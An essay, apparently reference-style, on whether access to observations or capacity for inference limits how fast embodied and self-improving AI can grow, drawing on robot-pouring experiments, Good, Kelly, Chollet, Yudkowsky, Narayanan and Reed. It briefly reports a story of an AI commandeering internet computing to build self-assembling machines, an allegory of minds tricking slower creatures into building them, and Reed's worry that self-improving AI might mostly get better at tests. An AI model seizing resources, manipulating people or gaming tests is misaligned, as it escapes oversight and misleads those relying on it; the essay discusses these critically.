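# Does access to observations, rather than reasoning, limit how fast an embodied agent's intelligence can grow?

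## What the question asks and where it came from

An embodied agent senses and acts in an environment it does not fully control. Examples include a kitchen robot and an AI system that runs the instruments of a chemistry laboratory. Such an agent can improve by collecting more observations, meaning any information it gets from its environment, whether by watching passively or by running experiments. It can also improve through better inference, the reasoning that turns observations and prior assumptions into beliefs, predictions and plans.

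Observations take time, money, and access to particular things and places. Inference runs on computers, which engineers have made faster and cheaper for decades. People who try to forecast how quickly machines might improve themselves disagree about which of the two limits the pace, so that adding more of the other would help little. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its designers might still learn about the world at roughly their speed if observation is the limit, but could soon surpass them if inference is.

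### A robot learns to pour water

Pouring a measured amount of water takes both observation and reasoning. Poured water does not go back into the cup, and water keeps flowing for a moment after the cup starts to tip upright, so a robot has to predict when to stop. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (Huang, Wilches and Sun, 2020) describes a rig in which a motor holds a cup above a vessel that stands on a force sensor. The rig goes through a full round of observing, inferring and acting sixty times a second. It reads the cup's angle and the weight of the water already poured, a small neural network calculates how fast the cup should turn next, and the motor turns it.

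A pour on this rig takes between 2.8 and 7.6 seconds, about as long as a person takes. Each calculation has to fit into a sixtieth of a second, but faster calculation would not shorten the pour, because the water would fall no faster. Faster thinking does not shorten calendar time, which is time as measured in the outside world.

Learning adds a slower loop around the fast one. The network had learned from recordings of people pouring out of nine containers. With a familiar red cup, the robot missed the target by under 4 millilitres on average, but with a wine bottle it overshot on every pour, by an average of 51 millilitres. A learner's prior is what it assumes, and how strongly, before it sees the data. This network's prior came from the nine containers and from its builders' decision to describe every vessel as a cylinder with a height and a diameter. The tall bottle fitted that prior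 badly. Huang and colleagues retrained the network on the measured results of 36 practice pours from the bottle, and the average error fell to 16 millilitres. That is an improvement of roughly one millilitre per practice pour, a crude measure of sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of data or experience.

At the rig's usual pace, 36 pours take less than five minutes of running water, but the total wait is longer because somebody has to refill the bottle and let the water settle. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar job, in which a robot learned from corrections to pour marbles (a stand-in for liquid) into a small bowl. Training took 40 minutes, not counting the time spent resetting the robot and testing it after every five attempts. A simulator avoids most of this waiting. *Robot Pouring* (2025), a study of what causes spillage, used 6,000 simulated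 pours of marbles, far more than anyone would want to run by hand. Even then, somebody first had to measure the density of the marbles.

Better inference can also replace practice, up to a point. In *FlowVLA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot pour set amounts of water from a coffee pot without seeing a scale. The camera images barely change during a steady pour, even as the water accumulates. A standard robot-control model missed the target by 67 grams on average after training on 758 demonstrations, and by 73 grams after 1,453. Those averages rest on only 15 and 12 completed pours, so the difference between them means little. Their own system, which keeps a running estimate of how much water has left the pot and how much more will follow, missed by 13 grams after training on the smaller set. But it also had extra observations from a force sensor at the wrist and from scale readings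 recorded during the demonstrations. A competing model with force sensing but no such running estimate missed by 50 grams, so the sensor alone does not explain the gain, though the scale readings may explain part of it.

The coffee pot also shows why the size of a recording is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from it. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. "Has the robot poured enough yet?" can be such a question. Another image of an unchanged stream of coffee takes up plenty of computer memory but provides only a small fraction of a bit towards the answer.

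### From Good's explosion to Sandberg's list

The question matters because of an idea much older than these robots, the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paragraph that made the phrase known, which Yudkowsky quotes in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

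Good was an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of a prior in the light of data. He did not believe in God, but according to Gizmodo, he gave God's existence a small positive probability because no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts out completely certain. Somewhat oddly, his famous paragraph leaves data out. He did think that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could build the first ultraintelligent machine. About the machines after that he wrote only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument treats design only as an intellectual activity, but a designer who has to build a prototype and watch it run before knowing whether the design works also needs observations.

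Anders Sandberg, a futurist, raised the missing part in an email of 19 January 2011 to the Extropy discussion list, a date that comes from the references in Loosemore and Goertzel's book chapter on the subject. At a workshop on intelligence explosions he had noticed how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, some expecting it to outrun society's ability to adapt and others expecting it to be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. He asked the list for "the key limiting factor for how fast intelligence can amplify itself" and offered seven candidates:

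1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
3. "gathering of empirical information (experimentation, interacting with an environment)"
4. the complexity of software
5. how much hardware the machines need, against how much there is
6. bandwidth
7. delays due to the speed of light

He added that people could suggest many more, and asked how anyone could find out which of them mattered most.

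Two months later, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) printed the email in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* and replied to it item by item. Sandberg had asked how fast an explosion would go, but they took his factors as reasons why one might not happen at all. They also renamed his third item the "inherent slowness" of experiments and of interaction with the environment. This is narrower than what he wrote, since an agent can also fail to gather information because it lacks money, permission or the right instrument. They set out to defend an increase in intelligence of a hundred to a thousand times the human level. At the upper end, they wrote, the next thousand years of science and technology might arrive in one year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor. The whole dispute is about that assumption. In an online thread about the essay, a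 reader asked why they were so sure that more subjective thinking time would speed up discovery much.

### Three things that may grow

"Intelligence growth" can mean growth in an agent's knowledge of the world, its skill at acting in it, or its ability to learn. For the pouring robot, knowledge includes knowing that water leaves a full cup as soon as the cup tilts, but leaves a half-full cup after a delay. Its skill can be measured by how many millilitres it misses by, and its ability to learn by how much practice it needs with an unfamiliar bottle.

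Skill can rise while the benefit from further practice falls, as apparently happened in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. The network that had practised with the wine bottle got much worse with the red cup, where its average error rose from 4 millilitres to 32. Retraining on the human recordings and the wine-bottle pours together reversed most of that loss. It also reduced the starting error with another unfamiliar vessel, a blue bottle, from 56 millilitres to 26. But after 54 practice pours with the blue bottle, the retrained network's error had fallen only to 25 millilitres, while the original network's had fallen from 56 to 14 after the same number. Each network had 15 test pours and the errors were widely scattered, so this is weak evidence of anything general.

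Good's argument depends on the ability to improve, since each machine has to be better than the last at designing its successor. Knowledge is different, because however clever a robot is, it cannot know the shape of a bottle that it has never seen and that nobody has described to it. Someone could reasonably think that observation limits knowledge quite strictly but hardly limits the ability to learn.

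### Three meanings of "limits"

A limit may be a ceiling, meaning that there are things an agent can never know however long it thinks. The coffee-pot robot cannot tell 100 grams from 200 with only a single image from the middle of a steady pour, because the two images are nearly the same. A memory of the pour so far, or another sensor, raises that ceiling. People also make claims about ceilings on intelligence itself. Salamon (2011) argued that humans are unlikely to be near the top of what is possible, because they are merely the first species clever enough to produce a technological civilisation.

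A limit may also be a cap on speed. Salamon's separate point that software can run much faster than a brain concerns this kind of limit, as does an example from Yudkowsky. He treats the intelligence explosion as a question of how much further improvement each improvement produces. If this return is below one, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, the result looks like ordinary economic growth, and if it is well above one, improvement explodes, provided that the rounds are short. To show how much the length of a round matters, he uses the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but the reaction could not sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late, so it doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky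 says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy, but it illustrates that the gain per round and the time per round are separate quantities.

For self-improving machines, the time per round is the generation time, from one system to its improved successor. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates it for different kinds of improvement. For software, training a new leading model takes about three months, though smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less. Producing a useful number of chips with a better design takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years.

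In the mildest sense of "limits", observations are one of several resources an agent uses, and it can make do with fewer by using more of something else. One way to tell this kind of limit from a hard cap is to ask whether money would shorten the wait. Ten robots with ten wine bottles would get through 36 practice pours in about a tenth of the time. But Huang and colleagues also tried a method in which the robot poured ten times, retrained, and poured again with the improved network. Extra robots would speed up each batch of ten, but the second batch would still have to wait for the first. Loosemore and Goertzel make the same point with the old remark that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, and they mention the growth of a silicon crystal as a physical process whose pace may be fixed.

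Someone can accept one of these meanings and deny another. A doctor running a cancer trial knows that a five-year survival rate takes five years to observe, whatever the budget, without having to think that anything about the drug is unknowable. Davidson and colleagues accept a ceiling as well as a cap. They expect software progress to reach physical limits eventually, after an improvement equivalent to about thirteen orders of magnitude more computing power, and they think training times make a very sudden explosion unlikely. But a distant ceiling and a three-month wait are both compatible with very fast growth, and they put the chance that software progress would keep accelerating by itself at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

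### The positions

The writer Kevin Kelly holds that knowledge of the world comes from experiments, which can run only as fast as the physical processes involved, so thinking alone cannot speed it up. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* similarly criticizes people who fear an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a "cornucopia" that simply pours out novelty. Others reply that people and machines use only a small part of the information in their existing observations. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that cleverer experimenters would find faster experiments. Economists who model research tend to treat thinking and experimenting as inputs that can partly replace each other, but they disagree about how far. Researchers also disagree about AI research itself. Davidson and colleagues expect it to be automated early because software is entirely virtual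 and the laboratories can generate the data they need, while others doubt that a system can keep improving on data from inside the computer.

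## The case that access to the world limits progress

People who expect access to observations to limit progress give different reasons. Some think that the necessary data do not exist yet, and some that a mind cannot develop beyond what its surroundings allow. Others point to the harm that mistakes can do in the real world, or to the lack of any record of how people do most jobs. These arguments concern different kinds of growth, and most imply a delay rather than a permanent limit.

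### Data that do not exist yet

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he attacks a story he quotes from people who expect a "Singularity", a burst of progress set off by self-improving AI. In the story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how to design artificial proteins. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better devices. Kelly supposes that such an AI appears on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

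Kelly argues that important data are missing. Nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it does not contain enough information, and thinking about an experiment does not reveal its result. He also argues that experiments take as long as the processes they study. Researchers studying a cell have to wait for its metabolism, and particle physicists have to wait for somebody to build a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes calendar time. Kelly concludes that an AI has to be embodied in the world to be useful, and that the speed of processes in the world will often determine how fast it can innovate.

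This conclusion is narrower than the essay's breezy tone and closing advice to relax suggest. Kelly has no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask. He rules out only instant results, so his argument predicts a delay in the growth of knowledge. The collider is a partial exception, since he says that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without one, but that limit lasts only until someone builds the machine.

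Kelly says that immortality would take "many generations of experiments" but doesn't estimate how many. If it took thirty rounds of two years each, the wait would be sixty years, however quickly anyone thought between rounds. If it took three rounds, the wait would be six years. Both of Kelly's premises could be true in either case, so they don't establish whether progress would take decades or only a few years.

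The premises also have little to do with the ability to learn. An AI system testing a change to its own training software has to wait for a computer to run the test, but not for a cell to divide. Kelly's restatement of the argument in The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds imagination and perseverance to what intelligence needs and suggests that humans can supply them. Perseverance seems an odd choice, because a machine can repeat an experiment without getting bored.

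### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, made a more sweeping argument in an essay of 2017. He denied that anyone could make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the mind alone. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

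Chollet argues that every intelligence specialises in some range of problems. He doubts, for example, that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also holds that intelligence needs the right surroundings to develop. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted person ten thousand years ago would have had no books and a language of only a few thousand words. People with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally exceptional things, and he infers that their surroundings hold them back, not their brains. He concludes that intelligence grows only when the mind, its senses and body, and its environment develop together, so improving the brain alone is not enough.

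In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, but he expects that improving one part of a system will turn another part into the bottleneck. He claims that the environment puts "a hard limit" on how intelligent a single mind can be, even with a superhuman brain. He also thinks that the progress of civilisation as a whole has been roughly linear and that AI will not change this. Unlike Kelly, he is talking about the ability to solve problems in general, not only about knowledge.

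Chollet supports the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has no bearing on the real world, because it counts every possible world equally, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Someone whose prior treats all sequences of heads and tails as equally likely will still call the next flip fifty-fifty after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession starts instead from the assumption that the coin has some fixed probability of landing heads, and that every value of it is equally likely beforehand. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

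$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A specialist rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% does better at first if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule almost catches up within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches 7%, while the specialist rule stays at 73%. A person is more general still, because a person notices when heads and tails follow a repeating pattern, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. So one method can be more general than another in any world with some regularity, and this is enough to answer Chollet's use of the theorem.

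Yudkowsky agrees that a general learner needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem, but he denies that it must need a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body. Chollet's premises don't show why it would. The coin example suggests that the answer depends on how much precision the agent needs. After 200 flips of the 73% coin, the estimate from Laplace's rule is typically off by about three percentage points, and halving that error takes about four times as many flips. Better reasoning about the same flips would barely help. An agent can therefore get a rough estimate quickly but needs many more flips to get a precise one.

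Yudkowsky replies to the point about high IQs that human brains are all nearly the same, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that humans would not walk on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. This example supports his case less than he thinks, because the rules of Go determine what follows from each move, so a program can generate every observation it needs inside the computer. Chollet could reply that, for Go, the computer contains the whole environment.

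The two disagree most directly about AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and can use computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be only fifty times faster. That would waste 95% of the extra speed, but progress would still be extremely fast. This is only a guess about a field in which people mostly wait for computers, and it does not imply a similar speedup for research on ageing.

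Much of what Chollet counts as surroundings is culture, such as language, mathematics and books. Unlike a child who grows up in the wild, an AI system trained on internet text has a great deal of this culture. His argument therefore applies to today's AI systems only to the extent that human skills were never written down, or that reading about a skill is no substitute for using it.

### Mistakes that cost too much

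The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that access to the world limits progress in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish methods, such as large language models, from applications, which are products that do a particular job. As methods became more general, some applications became easy to build. Developers now have to do little to make a translation program, and the program AlphaZero can master chess from little more than a description of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor say this has not happened with important applications that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences.

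Self-driving cars are the main example. They improved through the same loop as AlphaZero, in which a better system could drive or play in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the system. This took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars over two decades, because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the one before. Putting ten times as many cars on the road before the error rate had fallen would cause about ten times as many crashes, so companies expand in steps and wait for the results of each.

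Narayanan and Kapoor add two premises. The first is that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit; its people know it but have not written it down. Developers may therefore have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, and privacy concerns make it harder to share what they learn. The second is that new scientific or social knowledge is even slower to acquire, because it can require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, and societies limit how many of these anyone can run. They conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

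The argument therefore predicts a delay in skill at particular jobs and in AI's economic effects. It does not limit the ability to learn, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that it does. Much of the delay also comes from needing permission rather than from physical limits. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Laws are limits of this kind, but they do not protect anyone from an agent that ignores them. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan granted in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

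One of their examples supports the other side better than their own. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the tool was relying on doctors to have already recognized the condition it was meant to predict. Use in hospitals exposed the mistake, but an engineer could have found it without observing new patients, by asking when each input in the existing records became available.

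### What would count against the speed limit

Narayanan defended the speed limit in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra began by summarising his view that developers have to wait for data from real conditions, and that people do not want to be guinea pigs for a system that still has bugs. Narayanan corrected her on one point, saying that programmers will not always have to write special code for edge cases, the rare situations that designers did not foresee. An AI can learn to deal with them, he said, but it will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks.

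Cotra's reply was about transfer, the use in one setting of what an agent learned in another. Developers could train a system on games, code and simulations, where data are easy to collect, until it becomes very good at learning new things. She suggested that after ten million practice runs on video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. These figures are illustrative, but transfer on that scale would greatly reduce the time needed to collect real-world data. If each example took a month and a thousand copies of the system worked side by side, they would collect 10,000 examples in ten months, while ten million would take them more than eight hundred years.

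Cotra also questioned Narayanan's diagnosis of why AI agents are unreliable. Narayanan calls the problem a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that systems can do a task but not dependably enough to be trusted with it. Cotra suspected that the systems lack one or two abilities, above all the ability to notice and correct their own mistakes, and that reliability could follow quickly once they have them. Narayanan granted that the gap doesn't logically have to close slowly, but he thinks it likely will.

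To his credit, he named or accepted a number of observations that would count against him:

- AI systems generalise substantially from games to open-ended tasks, or someone builds truly convincing simulations of such tasks.
- Developers produce a real-world skill wholly or mostly in a laboratory, for example driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
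- By 2025 or 2026, people have a general personal assistant that works well straight out of the box.
- AI companies give their own systems broad authority, including over purchasing and large sums of money.

Some of these would be stronger evidence than others. Developers could produce a good personal assistant by training it extensively on real bookings and inboxes. That would confirm that systems need such training, but also show that it need not take long. The laboratory test is less ambiguous, but outsiders would struggle to check the result because, as Cotra pointed out, they do not know what the companies train their systems on.

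Narayanan's favourite test is to play rock-paper-scissors with a model and ask it to go first, and he wins every time. When he asked one model why he was so good, it answered, roughly, that he must be able to read robot minds. A newer model, o3-mini, recognised that he was choosing his moves to beat its own, but still got confused about taking turns. He used this to illustrate his hunch that better reasoning does not make up for a poor grasp of context. But the model had the observations it needed, since the conversation showed that it had moved first and its training text surely included the rules. It failed to put the two together, which is a failure of inference.

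*A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, an online summary of their conversation, objects that Narayanan gives no compelling reason why AI should not make another sudden jump like the one between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Narayanan's position has changed little since. In a set of slides, he wrote, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." In May 2026 he, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that simple operating systems written by students are easy to find online. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can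 work on their own for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. But the project hardly tests the speed limit, because a program that crashes during development hurts nobody and the agents can try again at once.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed also thinks that AI systems will have to learn on the job, but his argument does not depend on the cost of errors. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes on the expectation that once AI systems can do all of AI research, superintelligence in every field will soon follow, even if the systems hardly leave the data centre. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic. The argument itself is orderly:

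1. A system gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their systems would need for this practice.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot make up for this, because for most tasks the data do not exist at all.
4. Simulation cannot make up for it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from putting AI systems to work throughout the economy, or from rebuilding parts of the economy for the purpose.

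To support the first step, Reed points out how uneven the abilities of AI systems are. He describes a model that can beat Stanford law graduates at the bar exam without coming close to practising law. He also cites a company called Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building one training environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. He argues that companies would not need to do this if general ability spread easily from task to task. He admits that he may be underestimating how well this kind of training generalises.

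The second step rests on the difference between describing a task and doing it. The internet is full of advice on negotiation but has few move-by-move records of negotiations. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says that for most work other than programming, AI companies might as well not have the internet. Programming is the main exception because a program is itself text, and programmers have published enormous amounts of code.

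Reed then argues that sample efficiency cannot help, because if there are no relevant data, learning a thousand times more from each item still yields nothing. That is correct, but it is doubtful that there are no relevant data. Commentary contains some information about chess, and someone who has negotiated over salaries is not a complete novice at negotiating over houses. More importantly, the system gets relevant data from its first real attempt, and sample efficiency then determines whether it needs ten attempts or ten million. Reed has a good argument that a system cannot master most jobs before it leaves the data centre, but it does not show that mastering them afterwards would take long.

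His own story about the board game Twilight Imperium can be read the same way. A game takes around twelve hours, so he plays rarely and spends weeks preparing. His plans are useless by about the fifth minute, and he predicts that an AI fresh from the data centre would do no better. But somebody wins each game, and a player who learns more than the others from the opening rounds has an advantage for the remaining hours.

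### Goodhart's law and the unknown customer

Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice would fail. The first is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A test score may reflect real ability until someone works to raise the score itself, because they will also find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with ability. An AI that improves itself against tests in a data centre could therefore appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests, which is the "Goodhart singularity" of Reed's title.

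His evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks taken from real software projects. According to Reed, the people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. This is a serious flaw in the graders, but it doesn't establish that progress on the test is illusory, because the maintainers would accept the rest, and the share they accept could rise along with the score. Checking whether it does means asking the maintainers from time to time, which takes far less work than sending them every practice solution. The law is therefore a reason for regular checks against reality, but not for doing all of the practice there.

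The second reason is more fundamental and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that knowledge of what people want, and of what they would give up to get it, is scattered among millions of them, and that no central planner can collect it. Markets bring it together through prices as people buy and sell. (Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier.) Reed concludes that some data do not exist anywhere until customers can buy the product. Potential customers of a restaurant that has not opened cannot reliably say how often they will come back, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

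This limits what an agent can know in advance, however intelligent it is. But the takings of similar restaurants narrow the range of likely outcomes, and the uncertainty shrinks each week after the restaurant opens. The limit also applies only where success consists in other people's reactions, as in selling, politics and negotiation. Finding out whether a molecule binds to a protein may well require an experiment, but for Kelly's reason rather than Hayek's, because binding does not depend on anyone's preferences.

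### Can a laboratory find a better way to learn?

Reed doubts that automated researchers could design an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Evolution had such a set when it produced human learning. This is his reply to the objection that an AI would not need to know every job before leaving the data centre if it could learn any job quickly afterwards. If he is right, a lack of observations limits the ability to learn as well as skill, which makes his argument much stronger.

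Three examples cast doubt on this. Laplace derived his rule by mathematical reasoning, without data from coins, yet it works on coins that nobody has ever flipped. AlphaZero uses one method to learn several board games, and its practice for each comes from inside the computer. Evolution is an awkward example for Reed because it shaped human learning on the problems of foragers, yet humans can learn to fly aeroplanes. So the problems that produce a good learner evidently do not have to include the ones it will later solve.

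Reed's argument is stronger when applied to choosing between methods. Suppose one method learns faster from simulated customers who always tell the truth, and another learns faster from simulated customers who sometimes lie. Researchers cannot tell which is better for real work without knowing something about real customers. This follows from the same "no free lunch" theorem that Chollet used, because how good a learning method is depends on the kinds of problems it will be used on.

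But comparing two methods takes much less data than training a system from scratch. By a standard statistical calculation, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 50% takes a little under 400 attempts with each method. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for a range of jobs, and for slow jobs each attempt might last months. They could also run part of the comparison on old records kept out of the training data. Reed concedes that AI companies have real problems in-house, because they are their own customers for software and for some marketing and legal work. His claim that a good method cannot be found in this way is therefore too strong. He can claim only that the researchers would not know how widely their method works until they had tried it on jobs unlike their own.

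On this reading, he predicts a delay in skill and some extra uncertainty about the ability to learn. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, and he expects the world to look far from normal in fifty years. He also accepts that spending money could shorten the delay. A company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and very expensive. The cost depends largely on sample efficiency, meaning how many hours of recordings a system needs to learn a trade.

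## The case that much more could be inferred from the same observations

How many hours of recordings a system needs depends on how much it learns from each hour. Yudkowsky wrote a short story to argue that people learn far less from their observations than they could. The mathematics behind the story is sound, but it describes an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. The mathematics also doesn't support the story's best-known claim, about a falling apple, at least as most readers have understood it.

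### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night, stars start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. Each change is one bit of a message. Within five hours, people notice that the message nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are mostly alike. They conclude that somebody is sending a grid, row by row. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows of 512 groups, or 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half.

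Scholars then study the grid for ten years. To catch theories that fit the data only in hindsight, they sometimes show gifted students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive: that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. A third grid, ten years later, contains the first information about acceleration, and people have to revise their physics substantially. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

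The senders turn out to be rather dim creatures who live far more slowly than the people they contact. People eventually read the creatures' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the creatures did, and trick one of the creatures into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. In Arthur Frost's 2024 adaptation, which Yudkowsky reviewed, the creatures had sent a total of 167 minutes of video before the final stage of this plan.

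Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayesian statistics and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

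A story cannot be evidence of what real minds can do, because its author decides what its characters discover. But observation still matters a good deal in this story. A planet full of Einsteins spent ten years studying four million bits without settling which theory was right, then settled it with two minutes of new flickering. Two minutes were enough only because they had already worked out what each theory predicted.

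### What a yes-or-no answer is worth

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. As he puts it, nobody should expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts a definite answer to some question, and that the hypotheses predicting "yes" have a total probability of *p*. A "yes" eliminates the others, whose probability is 1 − *p*, and a "no" eliminates *p*. The learner therefore expects to eliminate

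$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p),$$

which is never more than a half, and reaches a half only when *p* is a half. The expected information in the answer, measured in bits, has its maximum at the same point:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\le 1.$$

A surprising answer to a yes-or-no question can provide much more than one bit of information. A learner who gives "yes" a one-in-a-thousand chance gets about ten bits from a "yes". But a "yes" is rare and a "no" provides very little information, so the expected information is only about a hundredth of a bit.

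Singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). If the answer to each yes-or-no question halves the number of hypotheses, about a thousand remain after ten questions and about one after twenty. Asking about the hypotheses one at a time would instead take about half a million questions on average.

Twenty bits is tiny compared with the four million in one of the story's grids. If none of those bits were redundant, a grid could in principle be enough to single out one hypothesis from a set whose size is a number with more than a million digits. Yudkowsky points out that a repetitive message contains no more information than a compressed version of it. In the story, about 7 bits in 32 change from one group to the next, so recording only the changes would take roughly 24 bits per group instead of 32, and further patterns would reduce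 this again. A bit also provides no information about things unrelated to it. As with the coffee pot images, the size of the recording is only an upper limit on what anyone could learn from it.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

A million equally likely hypotheses make for easy arithmetic, but in practice somebody has to decide which hypotheses to include and how probable each one is to begin with. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical field of algorithmic information theory, proposed a general answer in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. This is the standard against which Yudkowsky measures Einstein. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it in roughly these steps:

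1. Write everything observed so far as a string *x* of zeros and ones.
2. Find all the programs whose output begins with *x*.
3. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight.
4. To predict the next bit, compare the total weight of the programs that continue with a one and of those that continue with a zero.

The total weight of the programs that print *x* is

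$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ prints }x\ldots}2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

This is also the probability that a computer would print *x* if someone chose each bit of its program by flipping a coin. The shortest program that prints *x* contributes most to the sum, and its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*.

Such a predictor makes few mistakes in a simple world. Suppose the observations come from a program 500 bits long. No observation eliminates that program, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. But each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of a half or less, *M*(*x*) falls by at least half. This can happen at most 500 times, even if the observations go on forever.

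Solomonoff proved a more general bound in 1978, for worlds in which chance plays a part. Let *μ* stand for the true probabilities and *K*(*μ*) for the length of the shortest program that computes them. The expected squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, added up over all time, satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t}))^2\big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2+\text{constant}.$$

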